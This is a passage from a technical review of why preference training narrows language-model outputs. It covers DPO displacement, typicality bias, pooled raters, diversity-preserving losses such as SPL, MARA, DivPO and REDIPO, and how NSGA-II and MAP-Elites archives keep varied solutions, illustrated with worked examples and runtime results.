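| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | −0.003 | −0.004 | 47.5% |
| Dataset's own solutions | Baichuan2-33B | +0.158 | −0.073 | 44.2% |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen-7B | +0.002 | −0.313 | 44.5% |
| Dataset's own solutions | Qwen-7B | +0.057 | −0.078 | 46.6% |

Winners lost probability only when both responses in a pair came from the same model. The 13-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern with a larger fall in log-probability, 0.05 per token, which would make a 200-token response about 22,000 times less likely. Yet same-model pairs also gave the best test results for both models. So a fall in the winner's probability is a poor sign of damage by itself, since the probability may go to equally good answers.

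Displacement shows that DPO can weaken an answer that people preferred and strengthen one that nobody compared. It doesn't explain a lean towards the majority, because it can also spread probability more widely. Neither study measured diversity or minority opinions.

Displacement is among the most specific to gradient training of the mechanisms considered so far. But the loss leaves responses outside the pairs unconstrained because it depends only on the gap within each pair. An evolutionary algorithm minimising that loss could drift in the same way, though probably in other directions. PPO also uses gradients but has a safeguard, because a response that gains probability will start to appear in the policy's samples, where the reward model scores it.

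### Raters' taste for familiar text

Some of the narrowing may come from the preference labels. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They cite psychological research showing that people like things they have encountered before and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

As a measure of familiarity, *Verbalized Sampling* uses the log-probability that a base model gives to a response. The reward is then

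$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real usefulness and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bias. (The paper's formula also has a noise term, which does not affect the optimum.) To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct, and tested whether the more typical response got a higher rating for helpfulness. It tended to, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another.

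Putting this reward into the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Without the bias, equally good answers would keep their reference proportions, but the bias increases the share of whichever answer the reference model already produces most often. At a beta of 0.1 and an $\alpha$ of 0.57, the exponent is 6.7, so two equally good jokes that the reference model produces in a 60:40 ratio end up at about 94:6. The bias has less effect when beta is large, so even this data-based explanation depends partly on the objective.

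The real effect is probably smaller than that exponent suggests, because the estimates of $\alpha$ come from the log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For two responses of 100 tokens each, converting the estimate reduces the exponent to about 1.06, and the 60:40 ratio becomes only 61:39. Equally correct responses also may not be equally useful. A more typical response may be clearer, in which case raters were right to call it more helpful.

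More labels would not remove a bias that most raters share. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve such a bias.

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no training. Instead of asking for one joke, the user asks for, say, five, with a probability for each. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of a direct request and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. The trained model had therefore kept much of the variety that a direct request failed to bring out.

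*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a similar contrast. When researchers asked models to choose among options that should have been equally likely, over 94% of calls returned the same one. In some cases, the most likely option was more than a million times as likely as an alternative, and no permitted temperature setting could even them out. The paper attributes this to instruction training, so preference labels may be only part of the cause.

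### Pooled raters

A preference probability is an average over people, so it doesn't record which choices came from the same person. Suppose half the raters like coffee and dislike sugar, while the other half like tea and sugar. They compare plain coffee, sweet coffee, plain tea and sweet tea, and each rater prefers the drink that matches more of their two tastes.

| Comparison | First group | Second group | Pooled |
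|---|---|---|---|
| Plain coffee or sweet tea | Plain coffee | Sweet tea | 50/50 |
| Plain coffee or sweet coffee | Plain coffee | Sweet coffee | 50/50 |
| Plain coffee or plain tea | Plain coffee | Plain tea | 50/50 |
| Sweet coffee or plain tea | Divided | Divided | 50/50 |

The two remaining comparisons, sweet tea against each of the middle drinks, are also even. The Bradley-Terry model fits these results perfectly by giving all four drinks the same reward. If the reference model suggests the drinks equally often, so does the trained policy. It matches the pooled preferences exactly and has the highest possible entropy, yet half its suggestions are sweet coffee or plain tea, which are nobody's first choice.

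To fit a reward to each group, as some group-aware gradient methods do, training would need records of which rater made each choice. A system could then offer plain coffee to one group and sweet tea to the other. More labels without rater identities would not help, and neither would a better optimiser. An evolutionary algorithm that scores adapters with the pooled reward model can't recover the two groups either, because their preferences have already cancelled out in that model.

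### Local optima and repeated runs

EvoPref attributes preference collapse to each gradient run getting stuck in one of many local optima. Guo and colleagues cite a single earlier paper as evidence that fine-tuning a language model typically ends in one mode.

The losses do not create such traps. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO's loss, as a function of the policy, has only one local minimum, provided that the data covers every response the reference model can give. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that IPO is equivalent to a convex problem, where every local optimum is also a global one. DPO's loss is also convex in the scores of individual responses, although it may approach its lowest value only as the gap between scores grows without limit. When the data misses some responses, there can be many solutions, but in the three-response example they form one continuous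 line with no barriers. Any separate basins must therefore come from the network, because the loss is not convex in its weights.

The DPO run that ranked every training pair correctly fitted its labels too well, whereas a run stuck in a poor local optimum would struggle to reduce its training loss. Guo and colleagues define collapse as occurring despite a low training loss, which suggests that the loss does not penalise it.

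Repeated runs offer a more direct test. In Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' three-response experiments, ten random seeds gave almost identical learning curves, though a policy with three parameters is weak evidence about a large network. For language models, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, reports that one DPO model covered 34.7% of a grid of behaviours and that 28 models with different seeds together covered 54.3%. The extra seeds added some coverage, but the runs overlapped heavily, since three runs of that size with no overlap would have filled the grid.

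Heavy overlap is plausible because the runs start from the same policy. A standard adapter initially leaves the base model unchanged, so the seed affects only the adapter's starting weights and the order of the data. Guo and colleagues write that initialisation determines which minimum a run reaches, but these runs all begin by giving the same answers.

Guo and colleagues also cite two results about connected optima in neural networks. One found that paths of high accuracy connect separately trained solutions, and the other found that a straight path of this kind can connect networks that share a starting point. Neither paper studied preference training. From these results, they infer that different adapters trained from one base model may lie in the same connected basin, and they use this to justify blending adapters.

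This inference conflicts with their account of separate basins. If the adapters share a basin, no barrier keeps gradient descent from moving between them. If they don't, blending two of them could produce a model worse than either.

A weaker version of the claim could still hold when optima are connected. Models along a path can have the same loss and still give different answers, as in the three-response example, and a gradient run stops at only one of them. The loss then provides no basis for preferring one model over another, or for keeping several. A developer could still use gradients to collect several, by training again with different data or rewards.

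Comparing the clusters of prompts that repeated ORPO runs cover could help settle the matter. If different runs cover different clusters, then the preferences a run satisfies depend on chance, as the local-optimum account predicts. If they all miss the same clusters, the cause is something the runs share, such as the loss, the labels or the base model.

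## Gradient methods built to keep diversity

Guo and colleagues blame preference collapse on training a single model by backpropagation. If gradient descent itself caused the collapse, changing the loss or the training data while still following gradients should not help. Researchers have tested this prediction many times, usually without intending to. They have rewritten the objective, chosen the preference pairs differently, or trained the model to behave in several ways, in each case still training a single model by backpropagation.

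### A separate weight for entropy

The KL penalty combines two quantities, a cross-entropy and an entropy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

The cross-entropy is low when the policy's responses are likely under the reference model. Standard RLHF gives it the same weight as the entropy, $\beta$. In Soft Preference Learning (SPL), Slocum and colleagues give the entropy its own weight, $\alpha$, and maximise

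$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Collecting the three terms into one sum over responses shows where the optimum lies:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\big[r(y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - \alpha \log \pi(y)\big] = \alpha \log Z - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi), \qquad \hat\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(y)/\alpha}.$$

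Only the divergence depends on the policy, so $\hat\pi$ is the optimum. If a share $p$ of people prefer the first of two responses, the human odds are $p/(1-p)$, and the optimal odds are $(\text{reference odds})^{\beta/\alpha} \times (\text{human odds})^{1/\alpha}$.

When $\alpha$ is 1, the human odds enter the formula unchanged. If $\beta$ is also 0, the reference odds disappear and the policy matches people's preferences. These two settings give the preference-matching objective of Xiao and colleagues. The table shows how often the optimal policy suggests coffee when 70% of people prefer it to tea.

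| Objective | Reference suggests coffee 80% of the time | Reference suggests coffee 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF, $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$ | 99.99% | 99.92% |
| SPL, $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.1$ | 88% | 80% |
| SPL, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ | 73% | 67% |
| Preference matching, $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 70% | 70% |

With $\beta$ at 0, however, nothing keeps the text natural, which is why the plain version of preference matching broke down on OPT-1.3B. Xiao and colleagues therefore use a conditional version, which applies only the entropy term where the reference model's probability is above a threshold and the ordinary KL penalty where it is below. They tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, but hardly any full response is that probable, so these values make sense only for individual tokens. If the threshold applies to tokens, the policy matches people's preference proportions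 only among responses whose tokens all pass it.

Both versions were trained with PPO. The table gives the best threshold for each model at two values of beta, listing the result for standard RLHF first.

| Model and beta | Divergence from the reward model's preferences | Average length in tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 0.1 | 1.53 → 1.33 | 131 → 256 | 5.48 → 6.17 |
| Llama-2-7B, 1 | 2.23 → 1.57 | 108 → 254 | 4.82 → 5.64 |
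| OPT-1.3B, 0.1 | 1.16 → 0.68 | 110 → 229 | 6.81 → 7.08 |
| OPT-1.3B, 1 | 1.17 → 0.89 | 89 → 241 | 6.64 → 6.78 |

The divergence fell in all 18 of their comparisons, by 29% and 41% in the two they highlight. Those two use different betas, 1 for Llama and 0.1 for OPT. At a beta of 0.1, the best reduction for Llama was only 13%.

Response length may explain some of the gain. In several settings responses averaged 253 to 257 tokens, so many probably hit a length limit. Since the odds between two texts tend to be extreme when their lengths differ, making all responses equally long could lower the divergence without changing the opinions they express. Entropy was lower than under standard RLHF in all 18 comparisons, so these results are evidence of a closer match with the reward model, not of greater variety.

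SPL provides a cleaner test of whether gradients are to blame, because one version of it differs from DPO in a single coefficient. Its loss on a preference pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\Big(\alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\Big),$$

which is the DPO loss when $\alpha = \beta$. In their main comparison, which used the same preference pairs for both losses, Slocum and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 0.1 and raised $\alpha$ in steps to about 1.1. In all nine combinations of three quality measures and three diversity measures, SPL offered a better trade-off than DPO at higher sampling temperatures. It also beat three sampling rules designed for high temperatures in six of the nine. Both losses used gradient descent, so gradient descent cannot account for the difference between them.

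SPL's optimal policy is DPO's optimal policy raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$ and rescaled, which works like a temperature applied to whole responses. Ordinary temperature flattens each token's probability distribution separately, so a few bad tokens can ruin an otherwise good response. SPL instead preserves DPO's ranking of whole responses, so it never makes a minority answer more likely than a majority answer that DPO ranked above it.

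Quality still fell at high values of $\alpha$. The best results came from settings between DPO's and the proportional one at $\alpha = 1$, so the best-performing models still exaggerated majority preferences. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the labels may be responsible, since exaggerating the majority's choice can correct individual mistakes, as a vote does. Another possible cause is that the formula shrinks differences in probability under the reference model. At $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, text that is $10^{70}$ times less likely than a good response under the reference model becomes only $10^{7}$ times less likely if the reward model scores the two equally, and there is far more bad text than good.

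The benefit also depends on the task. When Slocum and colleagues let models attempt maths problems repeatedly, standard DPO did best on the easy and medium ones, where concentrating on the most likely approach helps. On the hardest problems in GSM8K, SPL beat standard DPO by 10% after 128 attempts and beat DPO at a raised temperature by 4%. Training with SPL at a larger $\alpha$ also improved models' calibration on multiple-choice questions, while training with DPO did not.

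*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) instead maximises entropy subject to a constraint on quality. If the constraint is a minimum average reward, the optimum again has probabilities proportional to $e^{\mu r}$, with $\mu$ set by how strict the constraint is. The developer chooses a standard of quality rather than a weight. The policy matches the proportions of people's preferences only if that standard makes $\mu$ equal to 1.

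### Rewards that favour neglected answers

A developer can also leave the KL penalty alone and change the reward. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* proposes mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which raises the reward of good responses that have a low probability under the reference model. It takes as its anchor a good response $z$ with a high reference probability. The condition for any other good response $y$ to end up equally likely is that its new reward equals

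$$\tilde r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Under this reward, the RLHF optimum gives every good response the same unnormalised probability, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\tilde r(y)/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}$. The correction cancels both the reference model's imbalance among them and their differences in reward. Where no response is good, the policy stays close to the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on language models and on a model that designs molecules, and report more diversity with no loss of quality under either forward or reverse KL.

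MARA aims to make all good responses equally likely, not to match the preferences of a population. If both drinks count as good, a 70:30 preference becomes an even split, and so does a 99:1 preference. A minority answer that falls just short of the definition of a good response gets no correction, so that definition matters a great deal. MARA also equalises probability across texts rather than opinions, so an opinion with ten acceptable wordings gets ten times the probability of an opinion with one.

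Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the frequency of its outcome, which makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. If the developer adds a KL penalty, beta sets how far the policy moves from those proportions towards the reference model. The method would cause a problem with a Bradley-Terry reward, which has no fixed zero. Rewards of 1 and 2 predict the same human preferences as rewards of 11 and 12, but the first pair would give a 33:67 split and the second 48:52. Taking the exponential of the reward first would remove the problem.

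*GDPO* (2024) learns from preference pairs using GFlowNets, a family of methods that train a model to sample outcomes in proportion to their reward instead of maximising it. It reports more diverse responses than existing methods produced. Its responses were also more concise than those of DPO-like methods.

### Different winners and losers

Another way to test the prediction is to change the preference pairs and keep the loss the same. A common way to make pairs for DPO is to sample several responses from the model, score them with a reward model, and use the best as the winner and the worst as the loser. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes only how the winner and loser are chosen. Its method, DivPO, puts the responses near the top of the reward range in one pool and those near the bottom in another. The winner is the most unusual response in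 the top pool, and the loser is the most typical one in the bottom pool.

Suppose drink suggestions are scored from 0 to 10 and each pool covers a fifth of the range. If five coffee suggestions score 9 or 10 and one tea suggestion scores 8, ordinary selection picks coffee and DivPO picks tea. If tea scores 7, it misses the winners' pool and DivPO also picks coffee. A reward model that has learned to mark down minority answers can therefore keep them out of that pool, however rare they are.

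Lanchantin and colleagues tried three ways of identifying unusual responses: low probability under the model, words that appear in few of the other responses, and judgements by another language model. In one experiment, they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. The original model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. They measured diversity as the number of different names, cities or jobs divided by the number of valid outputs. DivPO raised this by up to 30% compared with the original model and 45.6% compared with DPO that generated new responses during training. They report a 74.6% increase in diversity in a second experiment, which asked for five keywords for a story with a given title. Quality was similar to that of standard methods.

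DPO narrowed the output more when it generated fresh responses during training than when it used a fixed dataset. Generating responses during training creates a feedback loop, in which a narrower model produces narrower training data. DivPO counteracts this by favouring responses the current model rarely produces, and it did better with fresh responses than with a fixed dataset. DPO and DivPO take the same kind of gradient steps on the same loss, so the opposite results must come from the preference pairs they train on.

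Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, found much less benefit from DivPO. They compared it with their own method, REDIPO, which collects responses from both the base model and the finished assistant. The assistant rewrites the base model's responses, and a filter removes those that are unsafe or follow the instructions poorly. REDIPO then pairs responses of similar quality and prefers the one in each pair that adds more variety. The table shows the change in the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench, relative to the original assistant.

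| Model | REDIPO | DivPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +134% | 0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | +33% | −6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +44% | −4% |

The disagreement about DivPO probably comes from differences in the tests, since both papers used the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. In the experiment with invented people, Lanchantin and colleagues used a single prompt for both training and testing. One of their selection rules also favoured rare words, and the test counted the number of different names, cities and jobs. Learning to use more names is easier than learning to find different kinds of answer to unfamiliar questions.

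The source of the responses probably matters too. DivPO chose from responses that the assistant had already produced, so if the assistant gave one answer in many wordings, the most unusual response could be another wording of that answer. REDIPO uses responses from the base model, which bring back answers that the assistant seldom gives. Samuel and colleagues removed parts of their method in turn and found that its gains came mainly from the rewritten responses and from choosing pairs by added variety. Tuning may also matter, because DivPO depends on its threshold and selection rule, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than a rival's.

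REDIPO largely maintained scores on three benchmarks of general ability and instruction following, and it made models less likely to comply with direct harmful requests. However, its pipeline is more complicated and needs access to the base model. Developers of closed models rarely release base models, so outsiders could not apply REDIPO to those closed models.

### Several successful strategies

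Preference pairs that contrast success with failure do not show a model how to divide probability among several successful answers. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds that guidance for agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps. Diversity matters here because an agent that always buys a laptop charger through the brand's page, for example, has no fallback if that page is blocked.

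Direct Diversity Optimization (DDO) starts from a successful run and returns to a decision partway through it. A stronger model proposes different actions there and plays each one out to the end to check whether it also leads to success. DDO then sets target probabilities for the successful actions by raising their reference probabilities to a power between 0 and 1 and rescaling. Ko and colleagues used a power of 0.5, which turns a 90:10 split into 75:25. A power of 0 would make the split even, and a power of 1 would leave it unchanged.

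For each pair of successful actions, the loss is lowest when the model's odds match the target. This keeps the gap between the two actions from growing without limit, which happens under DPO when every label favours the same response. Pairs of a success and a failure still use the ordinary DPO loss, so their gap has no limit.

Ko and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on two grid-based games and a simulated online shop. DDO combined task success with variety of successful strategies better than the other training methods compared, which included DPO and two adaptations of DivPO. Every method learned from the same collected actions, so the difference comes from the loss. In the two games, training on these actions instead of separately sampled runs also raised DDO's success rate by 5 and 16 percentage points, and DPO's by 8 and 16.

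These results are strong evidence that a gradient run can learn more than one solution, but the labels recorded task success rather than human preferences. DDO also needs an environment that can return to an earlier state and, in these experiments, a 122-billion-parameter model to explore for a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

### Several modes in one model

A single network can also behave like a set of models if its input specifies which one to act as. *Forty Shades of Blue* introduces mode-conditioned diversity alignment (MODA), which adds a numbered token to the prompt and trains the model with reinforcement learning to respond differently to each number. The numbers have no assigned meaning, so nobody has to write personas in advance.

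MODA rewards a response for being different only if its quality passes a threshold, which depends on the prompt and on how well a frozen reference model does. Without this condition, the model could earn the reward by switching language, rambling or ignoring the question. The paper reports that MODA raised diversity, measured with sentence embeddings, by 29.1% over the base model and improved general capability by 22.4%.

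Each numbered mode in MODA acts as a separate policy, so MODA uses gradients to create between-policy diversity within one set of weights. But a mode's number does not indicate which views or styles the mode will favour, so matching users to modes remains a separate problem, as it does for an archive of adapters.

Xiao and colleagues cite Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), who argue in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward function cannot represent diverse preferences. MaxMin-RLHF is a group-aware method that fits several reward models to different groups of raters and trains the policy to maximise the reward of whichever group does worst. If 70% of people want coffee and 30% want tea, maximising the average reward without a penalty gives coffee every time. Maximising the lower of the two groups' rewards gives each drink half the time, because both groups count equally regardless of size.

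This is a standard of fairness, and it does not always require variety. In the earlier example, one group likes plain coffee and the other likes sweet tea. Suppose a drink earns one point from a group for matching its taste in sweetness and another for matching its choice of coffee or tea. A model that always suggests sweet coffee then earns one point from each group. No other policy can do better for the worse-off group, because the two groups' points always add up to two. The model could therefore be optimal by this standard even if it collapsed onto a single drink that is neither group's first choice.

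To give each group its first choice, the model has to know which group it is answering. Group Distributional Preference Optimization moves towards this by estimating how common each belief is within a group, then training the model on the preferences that go with each belief. Such methods need to identify the groups, and a small group provides few labels for learning its preferences.

### Dependence on a diversity measure

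Methods that reward variety directly also inherit the weaknesses of their diversity measure. Diversity Quality Optimization, from *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, samples a group of responses and rewards the group for the volume their embeddings span. For two responses with cosine similarity $c$, the determinant that represents this volume is $1 - c^2$. Two opposing views on the minimum wage with a similarity of 0.9 would score 0.19, while two texts on the same side with a similarity of 0.7 would score 0.51, so training on this measure would favour the second pair.

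How much diversity preference training removes depends on how diversity is measured. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) counts responses as different only if they differ in a way that matters for the task, such as taking a different approach to a problem. In its experiments, this kind of diversity did not collapse when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received further preference training, and it sometimes rose. However, the model had already been through preference training, so it may have had little diversity left to lose.

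The researchers also tested DARLING, a reinforcement learning method that rewards both quality and diversity. It generally produced at least as many meaningfully different responses as GRPO, and usually did even better when a language model judged diversity by the standards of each task. But on tasks with a single well-defined goal, where users want consistent answers, every training method they tested made the responses more varied.

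## How a population with an archive keeps different solutions

In an evolutionary algorithm with an archive, the population contains the candidates that compete to produce the next generation, while the archive can also contain solutions that have lost that competition. EvoPref uses the non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm II (NSGA-II) for its population and a grid like that of MAP-Elites (multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites) for its archive. NSGA-II and MAP-Elites discard solutions for different reasons.

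Suppose an algorithm has six adapters. Each has a score for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and each behaves in ways that the scores do not measure.

| Adapter | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average | Usual suggestion | Length of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | Coffee | Long |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | Coffee | Medium |
| C | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 | Either drink | Medium |
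| D | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 | Coffee | Short |
| E | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | Tea | Medium |
| F | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | Coffee | Medium |

Adapter E is the only one that usually suggests tea. It also has the lowest average, so an algorithm that kept the three adapters with the best averages would keep B, C and D and lose E.

### NSGA-II

In each generation, NSGA-II takes a population of $\mu$ solutions, makes $\mu$ new ones by altering copies, and keeps $\mu$ of the $2\mu$. Suppose the six adapters are three parents and three offspring, so $\mu = 3$ and three of the six are kept.

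NSGA-II first sorts the solutions into layers by Pareto dominance. One solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Nothing dominates A, B, C or D, so they form the first layer. B and C dominate F, which goes into the second layer. F dominates E, which goes into the third. The algorithm then fills the places from the first layer downwards. The first layer has four adapters for three places, so the algorithm must drop one.

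It decides by crowding distance, which measures how far apart a solution's neighbours are. For each objective $k$, NSGA-II sorts the layer by score. The solutions at either end get an infinite distance, which protects them. Every other solution gets

$$\sum_k \frac{f_k(\text{next above}) - f_k(\text{next below})}{f_k^{\max} - f_k^{\min}},$$

where the maximum and minimum are those of the layer. B lies between A and C on both objectives, so its distance is 0.3/0.5 + 0.4/0.6, or 1.27. C lies between B and D, and its distance is 0.3/0.5 + 0.3/0.6, or 1.10. NSGA-II therefore drops C and keeps A, B and D.

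To produce the next generation, EvoPref repeatedly picks two members of the population at random. The one in the earlier layer becomes a parent. If both are in the same layer, the one with the larger crowding distance becomes the parent. EvoPref then alters a copy of the parent.

All three remaining adapters suggest coffee. NSGA-II dropped E because other adapters scored better, and C because its scores were close to those of its neighbours. Crowding distance preserves variety in scores, so NSGA-II may drop an adapter whose scores are similar to another's even if the two behave differently.

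### MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites needs a single measure of quality and a descriptor, which is a set of measured features that determines where a solution belongs. The user divides the range of each feature into intervals to create a grid. In the example, quality could be the average score, and the features could be the usual suggestion (coffee, either or tea) and the length of replies (short, medium or long), which would give a 3-by-3 grid.

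The algorithm fills part of the grid with random solutions. It then repeatedly picks an archived solution at random, alters a copy, and measures the copy's quality and descriptor. The descriptor determines the copy's cell. The algorithm stores the copy there if the cell is empty, and otherwise replaces the existing solution only if the copy's quality is higher.

Suppose the six adapters arrive in the order F, E, A, B, C, D. F takes the cell for coffee and medium replies, E takes the one for tea and medium replies, and A takes the one for coffee and long replies. B belongs in F's cell and has a higher average, so it replaces F. C and D each fill an empty cell. The archive ends up with A, B, C, D and E, and four cells stay empty. It keeps E, which has the worst score of the six, even though it has discarded F, which dominates E.

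Keeping E can help later. If the algorithm picks E as a parent, a lucky alteration might produce an adapter that suggests tea, scores 0.8 and 0.7, and dominates both B and C. NSGA-II could reach such an adapter only by starting from one that suggests coffee.

Qian, Xue and Wang (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, list three common measures of such an algorithm's performance: the best quality found, the number of occupied cells, and the QD-score, which is the sum of the qualities of all archived solutions. In the example, these are 0.65, 5 and 3.05. When all qualities are positive, filling an empty cell raises the QD-score even if the new solution is poor.

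### Archives indexed by behaviour or by scores

EvoPref's archive uses the objective scores themselves as the descriptor, and a new solution replaces the one in its cell only if the new one dominates. Dividing each score into thirds gives another 3-by-3 grid for the six adapters. A and B each have a cell to themselves. C and D share a cell and neither dominates the other, so whichever is added first stays. E and F share another, and F stays because it dominates E.

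| Method | Adapters kept | Suggestions that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Best three averages | B, C, D | Coffee, either |
| NSGA-II | A, B, D | Coffee |
| Grid of behaviours | A, B, C, D, E | Coffee, either, tea |
| Grid of scores | A, B, F, and C or D | Coffee, and either only if C arrives before D |

The two grids have the same number of cells, but the grid of scores loses the only adapter that prefers tea. A finer grid, such as EvoPref's with ten intervals per score, would separate E from F. But adapters with equal scores and opposite preferences would still share a cell, and because neither dominates the other, the one added first would always keep the other out.

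Indexing by scores also weakens competition within cells. A much better adapter has different scores, so it goes into a different cell and doesn't replace the worse one. In Guo and colleagues' published algorithm, the archive can therefore contain an adapter that is worse than another archived adapter on every score, and such adapters still count towards the number of occupied cells.

A grid of scores works well for collecting trade-offs, such as a cautious adapter for risky uses and a more forthcoming one for ordinary requests. It preserves differences of opinion only when the scorers happen to rate the opinions differently.

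An archive indexed by behaviour protects variety only in the features that someone has chosen and found a way to measure. All five adapters in the grid of behaviours could, for example, share the same political views.

### Four mechanisms and the proofs about them

The example involves several mechanisms that discussions of archives often treat as one, although an algorithm can have any of them without the others. Crowding pressure favours solutions whose scores are unlike those of the rest. Under local competition, a solution competes only with similar ones. Memory keeps a solution after it is removed from the population. Archived solutions can also serve as parents, so the search can resume from them.

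Theorists have studied these mechanisms by proving how many solutions an algorithm evaluates on average before it reaches its goal. In most of this work, a solution is a string of $n$ bits, and the algorithm alters it by flipping each bit with probability $1/n$.

Guo and colleagues base their case for diversity mechanisms mainly on a 2025 paper by Dang, Opris and Sudholt. They summarise it as showing that algorithms that rely only on dominance need exponential time on one constructed function with two objectives, while NSGA-II and two related algorithms need only quadratic time because they also use crowding distance or similar information.

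*Illustrating the Efficiency of Popular Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms Using Runtime Analysis* (Dang, Opris and Sudholt, 2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, shows how such a gap can arise. It constructs a problem in which one objective counts the ones in a string and the other counts the zeros. The string of all zeros earns a bonus of $n+1$ on the first objective, and the string of all ones earns the same bonus on the second. These two strings dominate all the others, and no other string dominates anything.

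A simple algorithm called GSEMO deletes every dominated solution. Once it finds the all-zeros string, for example, it deletes everything else and can reach the all-ones string only by flipping every bit at once. That takes at least $n^n$ evaluations on average, or about $10^{26}$ for 20-bit strings.

The number of evaluations NSGA-II needs to solve the problem grows roughly as $\mu n \log n$. When it finds the all-zeros string, the other strings drop to the second layer, but the population still has room for them. The string with the most ones stays because it is at an end of the layer, where crowding distance is infinite, so it can keep improving. The proof also requires the algorithm to remove duplicates. Dang and colleagues note that most earlier analyses had proved only the same guarantees for NSGA-II as for much simpler algorithms, so its advantage depends on the problem.

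Qian and colleagues isolated the effect of local competition by comparing MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, in which a newcomer replaces the worst member of the whole population if it is better. Everything else was the same, including the population size and how solutions were altered. One task was to choose a limited number of items, such as sites for sensors, where each extra item adds less than the one before.

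With the number of items as the descriptor, MAP-Elites reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value in polynomial time. On at least one instance, the ordinary algorithm needs exponential time to reach about half the best possible value. Qian and colleagues attribute the difference to stepping stones. MAP-Elites keeps a good choice of three sites even though larger sets score higher, and that choice can lead to a good choice of four.

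An archive can have a solution in every cell without having the best one for each. *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (Bossek and Sudholt, 2023) studies MAP-Elites on bit strings of length $n$, with one cell for each possible number of ones. Filling every cell takes at most about $n^2 \log n$ evaluations, whatever measure of quality the algorithm uses. But finding the best solution in every cell can take exponential time, because the middle cell alone covers an enormous number of strings. Bossek and Sudholt also prove that MAP-Elites solves particular problems quickly, but they warn that these results depend on a descriptor that fits the problem. For example, one of the proofs no longer holds if zero and one swap meanings at some positions.

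An archive allows a smaller population, because the population no longer has to hold every good trade-off found so far. *An Archive Can Bring Provable Speed-ups in Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms* (Bian, Ren and colleagues, 2024) proves that this makes NSGA-II faster on two standard problems. Without an archive, an algorithm can also accept new solutions that are worse than ones it has already discarded. *Not Just for Archiving* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which such solutions made up nearly half of the final population on some problems.

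Ren and colleagues compared an archive that only stores solutions with one that also supplies parents for new solutions. Their test problem has a broad middle range of good trade-offs and two isolated ones, all zeros and all ones, which the algorithm can reach from the middle only by flipping $k$ particular bits at once. With a population of two and an archive that only stores solutions, the expected time to find every trade-off is $n^{\Omega(n)}$, where the exponent grows with $n$. If the algorithm instead draws half its parents from the archive, the expected time falls to the order of $\mu n^k$, which is polynomial when $k$ is fixed.

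The archive makes this difference because a small population can pass over a region early, settle elsewhere, and then be unable to return. Ren and colleagues also describe the problem that removed adapter C in the example. Solutions can be far apart in design but close in score, and the usual diversity rules tend to discard them even when they would be useful starting points. Experiments on four practical problems, including route planning, broadly supported the proofs.

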